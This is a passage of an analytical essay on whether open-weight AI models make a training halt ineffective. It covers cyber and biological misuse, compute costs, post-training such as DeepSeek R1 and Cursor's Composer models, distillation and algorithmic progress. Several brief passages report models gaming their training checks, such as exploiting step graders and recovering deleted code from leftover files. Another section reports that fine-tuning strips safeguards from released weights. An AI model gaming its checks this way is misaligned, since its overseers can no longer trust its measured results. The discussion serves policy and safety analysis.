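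The same statement is also good evidence for the opposing view. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave the agents no capability beyond a typical attacker's. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, three weeks before the statement, officials said experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. On this account, AI makes familiar crimes faster and cheaper, and organisations with sound basic security can stop most of them.

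Defenders can use the models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal group can. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks much of organised cybercrime could change deeply once criminals run agents this capable on their own machines, with one person managing several agents through every stage of a break-in.

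Even if Papadatos and Saxe are right about hospitals and organised crime, the result may not be a catastrophe on the scale that advocates of a halt fear. A large increase in theft and extortion would do serious damage, but governments and companies could respond while it was happening.

### Biological weapons

A model that helped someone cause a pandemic would be a much better case for premise 3. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biological tasks relevant to making a threat, to see what a malicious user might achieve. That version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of biological risk. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open models of the time.

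That result is now more than a year old, and the best open models have improved much since then. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5, released in the same month as gpt-oss, as "High" for biological risk, though it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. By April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, 151.6 against 150.0. General scores are a poor substitute for a biology test, but they make it hard to rely on the gpt-oss result when judging current models.

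In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Even a correct answer does not give a novice the materials or laboratory skill to use it.

Closed models were as capable some months ago as open models are now, and no catastrophe followed, but this is only weak evidence that current open models are fairly safe. The companies that served those closed models could filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, and people who run a model privately can avoid all three. On the public evidence, current open models do help criminals, but nobody has shown that they give an individual the means to cause a catastrophe. The uncertainty is greater for biology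 than for hacking, because the direct tests for biology are older or measure something else.

### The hardware for one copy

The number of chips a model needs depends mainly on how much memory its weights take up. That memory, in bytes, is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with one trillion weights at 4 bits each needs 500 GB for its weights. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone require seven chips. The operator would use eight, partly because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and partly because such chips usually come in servers of eight.

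The same calculation applies to two released models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion weights, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives Kimi K3's as 2.8 trillion.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits each | 80 GB chips for the weights alone | Likely number in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 | 4 |
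| Example in the text | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 24 |

Storing each weight at 8 bits, as CAISI did when it ran GLM-5.2, doubles the memory needed compared with 4 bits. Newer chips have more memory, so the same model needs fewer of them. An ordinary company or a well-funded criminal group can afford any of these set-ups, especially if it rents the chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use.

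Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier. Small models keep catching up because developers keep training better ones, so their progress would slow or stop if a halt covered that training.

### Running thousands of copies

Some fears about AI involve large numbers of copies of a model working at once, for example as a research staff or an army of hackers. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy the file as often as they like, but the number of copies they can run at the same time depends on the chips available to them.

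A server loads the weights once and uses them for many tasks in parallel, so each working copy needs its own working memory but not its own eight chips. In the trillion-weight example, eight chips have 640 GB of memory, which leaves 140 GB after the weights are loaded. If each agent's task history takes up 5 GB, one server can hold 28 agents. Ten thousand agents would then need 358 servers, or 2,864 chips, at a cost of about $75 million a year at the same assumed rent. If each history took up 10 GB, the number of chips would roughly double. Agents on the same server also share its speed, a further limit that these figures leave out.

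AISI's tests give another estimate of the cost. An attempt at "The Last Ones" used up to 100 million tokens, which AISI priced at about $46 for GLM-5.2. At that rate, ten thousand attempts a day would use up to a trillion tokens and cost up to about $460,000. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, so this would be about 2.5% of its traffic. Enough computing power for a large AI workforce is therefore already for sale, but a buyer on this scale would need a lot of money and would be conspicuous.

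Someone who owns the chips doesn't need a hosting company, but most chips are in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Demand is also growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's June brief. Moonshot, which had Kimi K3's weights before anyone else, still ran short of computing capacity within three days.

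Running many copies of a model also does little to make up for abilities it lacks. Ten thousand copies share the same weaknesses, so they will tend to fail at the same steps. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to recognise, as in breaking into a computer. They help less in research, where someone has to judge which of ten thousand results are worth following up. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, on top of the chips that run the AI researchers.

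## How further training improves a released model

Extra copies of a model share its weaknesses, but further training changes the weights and can remove a weakness from every later copy. If people could do this cheaply and without limit, the second half of premise 3 would be true, and a released model that is not dangerous today could become dangerous during a halt without a new pretraining run. Developers have four main methods of further training, and most serious projects combine several.

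### Four ways to change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a released model further. The developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to predict each answer token by token, as in pretraining. This mainly requires good examples and people who can recognise them. Fine-tuning quickly teaches a format, a style or a routine, but a model that imitates its examples rarely becomes much better than they are.

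Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked answers. It needs problems whose solutions a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. In the version that DeepSeek uses, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the checker gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The program then works out an "advantage" for each attempt:

*A* = (*r* − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

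Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. If its chance of success is one in a thousand, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success.

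Distillation is fine-tuning a model (the student) on examples written by a stronger model (the teacher). The student learns from the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers, and the developer doesn't have to pay experts to write hundreds of thousands of solutions. The developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

Continued pretraining trains the model further to predict the next token in a large body of text, usually from one field. It needs much more text than fine-tuning and is the most direct way to add knowledge. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of its value by Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor gave copies of a small Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then put each copy through the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy had become at predicting code, the more it gained from the reinforcement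 learning.

### How DeepSeek made R1

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in *Nature*, and the longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the data and costs. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

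DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It prompted the model to reason before answering and rewarded it only for using the right format and getting the right answer. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and it wrote poorly on other subjects.

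DeepSeek made R1 itself in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions, based largely on R1-Zero's own correct answers.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic.
3. It had the resulting model solve a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole collection.
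4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The reinforcement learning used only about 80,000 questions with checkable answers. The table compares R1-Zero and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base model.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, school mathematics contest | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
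| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1 gained most in contest mathematics and programming, where DeepSeek had plenty of problems that a program could check quickly. It gained much less at repairing software. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on these tasks because their tests take a long time to run. R1 was slightly worse than V3 at following format instructions.

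V3 is an imperfect baseline because its post-training already included distillation from an R1-series model, according to a passage from DeepSeek's own V3 report quoted by Willison. The table may therefore understate what post-training added to the base model. It could also overstate the gain if some 2024 contest problems were in the training data. DeepSeek checked for this with the 2025 AIME, which was held after it had trained the model. R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average and V3 solved 3.3, so most of the gain was real.

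### What R1 cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 took another 41,000, for a total of 147,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $294,000. The two training runs together lasted less than twelve days.

Counted the same way, training V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours, or $5,576,000, so R1's post-training added only about 5% to the cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* also reports that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The base may have cost far more than that. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

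The $294,000 also leaves out staff and trial runs. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. It had also tried a grader that scored each step of a solution, but models learned to exploit such graders. A group that follows the published recipe can skip many of these failures, so its costs might be closer to the official figure than DeepSeek's were. It would still need a base model as good as V3. For a halt, the most worrying feature of this case is that an open release supplies a strong base.

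### What outside groups have added

DeepSeek had trained R1's base model itself and knew it well. Premise 3 requires that people who had no part in making a model can improve it, and Cursor has done this twice. In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model made from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Cursor continued the pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning in simulated copies of its own editor.

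| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of the best closed models of the time, which scored 63.9%. But the comparison favors Composer 2, because Cursor built the test from its own engineers' work and trained the model with the same tools used in the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 with its own set-up, and measured against that score the gain would be less than a point. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's figure was 50.8%, which still leaves a gain of 11 points.

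Two months later Cursor released a successor built on the same base. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In a typical task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to write it again so that the program's own tests pass. The new model scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents, so Cursor's own claims aren't the only evidence that a second round of training on the same base improved the model.

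Cursor did this training on a large scale. Moonshot referred to Cursor's "high-compute RL training" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). For Composer 2, Cursor used AI chips in three regions of the world and a system that could start more than 500 simulated computers a second in each cluster. The training was also delicate, and broke down after about a hundred steps when the chips used a faster, slightly less exact form of division. For Composer 2.5, Cursor said that 85% of the compute budget went to additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the other 15% was Moonshot's original training, Cursor used between five and six times as much computing to improve the model as Moonshot used to make it.

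R1's 5% is therefore a poor guide to how much further training a large improvement now takes. Cursor's next project also suggests that it sees a limit to what it can get from Kimi K2.5. It is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computing, on a cluster with the power of a million H100 chips. It expects "a major leap" from the new model. A halt on large training runs would stop that project, whether or not it also covered Composer.

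Smaller groups can also improve a released model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the company Prime Intellect made from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion weights. Prime Intellect used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips, and the paper reports the best results for a model of its size in mathematics, programming and science. At $3 per chip per hour, 512 chips cost about $37,000 a day. Prime Intellect also published its training software, so the next group will need less skill.

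OpenAI, however, failed to bring gpt-oss up to the level of o3 in biology through further training, which suggests that skill and determination can't always make up for a weak base model. gpt-oss was much smaller than today's best open models, so the result does not establish a limit for them.

These cases only partly support premise 3. A capable company can bring a released model close to the leading models in one field, if it can afford the computing and a program can check the model's work. None of these groups made a model better than the best closed models in every field.

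### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

How much reinforcement learning can improve a released model depends partly on whether it leads the model to solutions it would not otherwise have found, or only makes it produce more often the correct solutions it already finds on rare occasions. If it only does the latter, pretraining limits how far the model can improve, and a halt on new pretraining would keep every released model within that limit.

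To study how further training improves a model, researchers use pass@*k*, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. This measures how reliable the model is when *k* is 1, and what it can do at all when *k* is in the hundreds.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the hardest problems solved on a school-level test. The base model had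 solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that training had made the models better at picking solutions they could already produce, and had sometimes narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

Most of the evidence against this view comes from tasks that the base model cannot do at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on a family of puzzles, and it fully solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 of the puzzles, it solved all 100 that were held out for testing. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) found something similar in models that handle images, on spatial tasks that the base model had failed regardless of the number of attempts. Cursor's results for Composer 2 also point against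 it. As the model trained, both its average score and its score with several attempts at each task rose. The second score should have stayed flat if training only taught the model to choose better among answers it could already produce.

Several papers try to reconcile the findings. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two phases. The model first concentrates on methods that already work and may lose others, but prolonged training can lead it to new ones. If so, Yue and colleagues may have studied models that had not trained for long enough, and they themselves suggested that larger scale might overcome the limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes simple steps reliable enough for the model to combine them into solutions that the base model never reached. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable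 from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes evidence for such combination, but considers it unclear how far models can learn completely new skills. A survey from August 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), concludes that whether training takes a model beyond its base's abilities depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

Reinforcement learning still seems to build on abilities the model gained in pretraining and to work poorly where those abilities are missing, as in DeepSeek's failure with its smallest models. But the claim that it never takes a model beyond what its base can do now looks too strong.

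The distinction between sharpening a model's existing skills and adding new ones also matters less for a halt than it first appears, because greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it will finish the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will finish about 36% of the time. In one sense the training has only sharpened an existing skill, but people can now use the model for a task it almost never completed before.

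The need for a checker is a firmer limit. DeepSeek calls reinforcement learning at scale an open challenge for tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing. When DeepSeek used another AI model to judge helpfulness, the judge's scores kept rising while the trained model's programming got worse. Even good checkers can miss shortcuts. During training, Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it again. Skills learned from checkable problems also carry over unevenly to other tasks. The August survey cites a finding that they help much less with answering general questions.

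These limits leave more room for improvement in hacking than in biology. A program can check whether an attack on a test computer worked, but not whether a laboratory procedure would. The programmer and blogger antirez thinks open models are among the milder risks of AI, but he expects motivated people to do "significant RL training" on them for hacking. AI research lies somewhere in between, because a program can check whether a change makes a small model train faster but can't easily check whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

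### Why distillation needs a stronger teacher

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could clearly extend a student model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Distillation also takes little compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned six released models, four from Alibaba and two from Meta, on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model then scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts in total. That version scored 47.0%.

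DeepSeek did not publish the cost of distilling the 32-billion-weight model, but it can be roughly estimated. The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and training used them two or three times. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or around 2 × 10^21 operations in total. If an H800 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training takes between 1,100 and 1,750 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs at most about $3,500.

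None of the six students matched R1 on any of the five tests that DeepSeek reported for them. Distillation passes on ability that already exists, so it depends on someone else having built a stronger model. DeepSeek likewise concluded that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. If a halt stopped the leading companies from building better models, other developers would no longer get better models from them to distill, even if those developers ignored the halt.

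The best closed models are still some months ahead of the best open ones. During a halt, developers could close much of this gap through distillation, by training open models on the outputs of closed ones, as long as companies kept serving the closed models to the public. The leading companies could slow this by restricting access, and outsiders could not distill from unreleased models while those stayed private.

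A model can also help train its successor, as R1-Zero did when it supplied solutions used to train R1. In that case, reinforcement learning had produced the new ability and distillation passed it on. A halt on frontier models alone would not end this cycle, which is one reason some proposals also limit post-training.

If Chinese developers have distilled American models on the scale alleged, the short lag of open models shows how quickly open developers can follow a leader that is still advancing. They would probably advance more slowly if the leader stopped. Some of the copying may be accidental. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train V3-Base on other models' answers, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

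Reinforcement learning can work without such help. DeepSeek also used it to train a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion weights. The original model was released in August 2024, before there were any reasoning models whose solutions it could have learned from. After DeepSeek's training, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Another 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored much higher, at 55.5%, after learning from R1.

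### Safeguards and tamper resistance

Because anyone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards, some researchers are trying to build models that resist such training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the results, which are modest. Researchers who develop these defences often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred training steps. The longer-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

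A more promising approach is to filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns a dangerous subject. Casper and colleagues find that this works best for whole fields of science and poorly for habits such as refusing harmful requests. One filter needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

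antirez thinks that filtering could keep future open models safe in biology, since a model with no grounding in a field can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Casper and colleagues are less confident. They cite an experiment in which a filtered model could still answer questions on the missing subject when it had a relevant text in front of it. They also point out that even thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the harder part for an attacker may be getting suitable training data. And a developer has to build in these protections before release, which does nothing for the copies that people already have.

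## Better tools, longer computation and more efficient training methods

A ban on large training runs would still allow people to improve AI in other ways. They can write better software around a released model, or give it more computing time for each question, without changing its weights. Researchers can also find training methods that reach the same capability with less computing, so a training run that is too large to hide today might be easy to hide in a few years. The model's underlying capability eventually limits the gains from better software and longer computation, but more efficient training has no obvious limit. It is the main reason some advocates of a halt want to restrict research as well as computing.

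### Better software around the same model

The benefit of a tool or a piece of scaffolding is hard to measure because each one helps on different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing *C* scores higher when it gets a new tool. The researchers estimate *C*′, the amount of training computing that would have produced the same score without the tool. The gain is *C*′/*C*, so a gain of 5 means that the tool raised the score as much as training with five times the computing would have.

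Davidson and colleagues applied this to fourteen techniques, using results from other people's papers. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
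| Agent software that splits up a task and learns from failed attempts | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Teaching the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The tool-using model, Toolformer, had 6.7 billion weights, yet on those tests it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and had used about twenty times as much training compute. But a calculator doesn't improve a model's translations, whereas more pretraining improves almost everything. A gain equivalent to twenty times the training compute on one kind of question therefore doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with twenty times the compute. Several of the techniques also work only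 on models that are already large, and Davidson and colleagues could not say how large the combined gain would be.

These figures are three years old, and part of the gain is no longer available because released models have often already been trained to reason step by step and use tools. In the more recent tests of Kimi K2.5 described earlier, the same weights scored about eight points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual in Moonshot's set-up than in Cursor's. That difference is almost as large as the improvement Cursor measured from all its further training, though the two set-ups may have differed in more than their scaffolding. On Terminal-Bench, the gap between the set-ups was only 3.5 points.

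A halt could hardly prevent such gains, because an inspector at a data centre would see only a released model in ordinary use. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" by adding protective measures before a model reaches a capability level known to be hazardous. The developer of an open-weight model has to judge the size of that buffer before release, without knowing how much other people's software will later improve the model.

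### More computing for each question

A model can use extra computing at inference in two ways: by making many attempts at a problem, or by reasoning for longer in a single attempt. If a program can check the answers, and each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give it more than 99%. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, it needs about 700,000 for an even chance. If it has no chance of producing a solution, more attempts will not help. The small Qwen model that at first solved none of its puzzles may have been in that position until further training changed its weights.

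When there is no checker, a common method is to take the answer the model gives most often. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and its most common wrong answer in 25%. With enough attempts, this method will almost always pick the right answer. If the percentages are reversed, it will almost always pick the wrong one, and more attempts make that error more likely. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

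Longer reasoning quickly becomes expensive. In published results, reasoning models' scores tend to rise by a similar number of points each time the number of tokens is multiplied by a fixed factor. If a tenfold increase added ten points, going from 50% to 80% would take a thousand times as many tokens. For GLM-5.2, that would raise the cost of an attempt at AISI's simulated company network from about $46 to $46,000. A government or a rich criminal group could pay that for one important target, but not for every target.

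Longer computation can still produce large gains. Epoch AI's 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on tests of science and mathematics as they would have from ten times the training compute. Much of that gain depended on reinforcement learning that taught the models to use the extra time well. Today's released models have had that training, so their scores already include some of the benefit.

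During a halt, enough computing at inference might still make an existing model catastrophically capable. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who helped write its draft agreement, argues that governments would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which is much harder. He adds that if reaching that capability took a great deal of computing, it might be feasible only on large clusters, which would already be monitored under the agreement. The levelling-off described above makes such a leap from longer computation alone less likely, but it is less reassuring for hacking, where a program can check each attempt.

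### How fast training gets cheaper

More efficient training could also undermine a halt by letting people train new models with the computing power they are still allowed to have. Researchers call these efficiency gains algorithmic progress, although the term also covers better training data.

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for a model's error in predicting the next token:

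*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. To account for progress, the researchers assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by factors that grow every year. Because the compute used in a training run is proportional to *ND*, those factors show how much better methods reduce the compute needed. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about three, each year.

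Progress was sometimes sudden. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, appeared in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate that it alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate equals almost two years of average progress.

A threefold gain in training efficiency per year has become a conventional estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two other sources with similar figures, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Ho and colleagues advised caution about projecting their trend over many years. It implies that improvements in methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in computing, yet they had not directly observed a gain even half that large. They also found no compelling evidence that modern methods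 could make very small models as good as much larger ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they cut compute by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer. This saving grew with the size of the training run. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

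Extending this trend to the large runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold saving in compute. A better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data, which also matters more at large scale, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all other improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total saving of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total over the same period could be only about 20-fold.

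On this account, much of the progress credited to new inventions came from developers putting more and more computing into a design from 2017. A halt that capped the size of training runs would cut off that source of gains. But the evidence has a large gap. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights, and the LSTM results stop more than five orders of magnitude short of the runs to which Gundlach and colleagues apply them. The experiments also leave out post-training.

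A later experiment avoids most of that extrapolation by measuring only small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. When both were updated, the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show every benefit of newer designs. Most of the data gains came from choosing better pages from the same web crawl, which nobody can keep doing indefinitely.

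Other recent estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least training compute that any model had used to reach each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell 16-fold a year by one averaging method and about 60-fold by another, and the post's best guess is 20-fold. As a check, the full post compares two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one was better and used about a tenth of the training compute. But the rates for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that a few unusual models strongly influence the result.

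The post calls this "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly others can match a capability someone has already reached. It includes gains from distillation and from developers tuning their models to popular tests. Progress during a halt would probably be slower than the catch-up figure without new, stronger models to distill.

Anson Ho, first author on the threefold estimate, has also raised his estimate. In the Epoch AI review, he puts the rate at about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He says he is uneasy about the figure because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a similar kind of model released almost six years earlier. He thinks better data, including data generated by other models, explains much of the gain.

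The lower estimates seem the better guide to pretraining during a halt, because they rely less on larger runs or stronger teachers. Post-training matters most to someone who starts from a released model, but Epoch AI found too little public data on it to work out a trend.

### How a limit on training wears away

Suppose a capability takes 10^24 FLOP to train today. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, supply about 10^22 FLOP in a week. They would need almost two years for the run. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then after three years it will be

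10^24 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

and the same chips could finish in roughly four weeks. The result depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Compute needed after three years | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | About six months |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | About four weeks |
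| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^21 FLOP | About 17 hours |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | About two hours |

The example shows how quickly a fixed limit can become ineffective, but a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today is not a new danger. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much, and its weights are already public. A halt is meant to prevent models much more capable than the best existing ones. Nobody knows how much computing those would take, but suppose it is 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. If that requirement fell threefold each year, it would be a little over nine years before sixteen chips could train such a model in four weeks. With a tenfold fall each year it would be about four and a half years, and with a 1.57-fold fall about 23. A group with more hidden chips would be able to do it sooner, and another advance like the transformer could shorten the wait by two years at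 once.

This would happen even if no company had ever published a model, because someone who trains a new model from scratch with better methods does not need anyone else's weights. But released models make the work easier, and anyone who starts from one can apply better reinforcement learning methods to it directly. A limit on post-training would therefore also become less effective over time, at a rate that nobody has measured.

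### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap on training would not last without a cap on research. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's minimum to keep the same level of control. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. A sudden advance could come with little warning, and a completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that limits on computing would hardly affect it.

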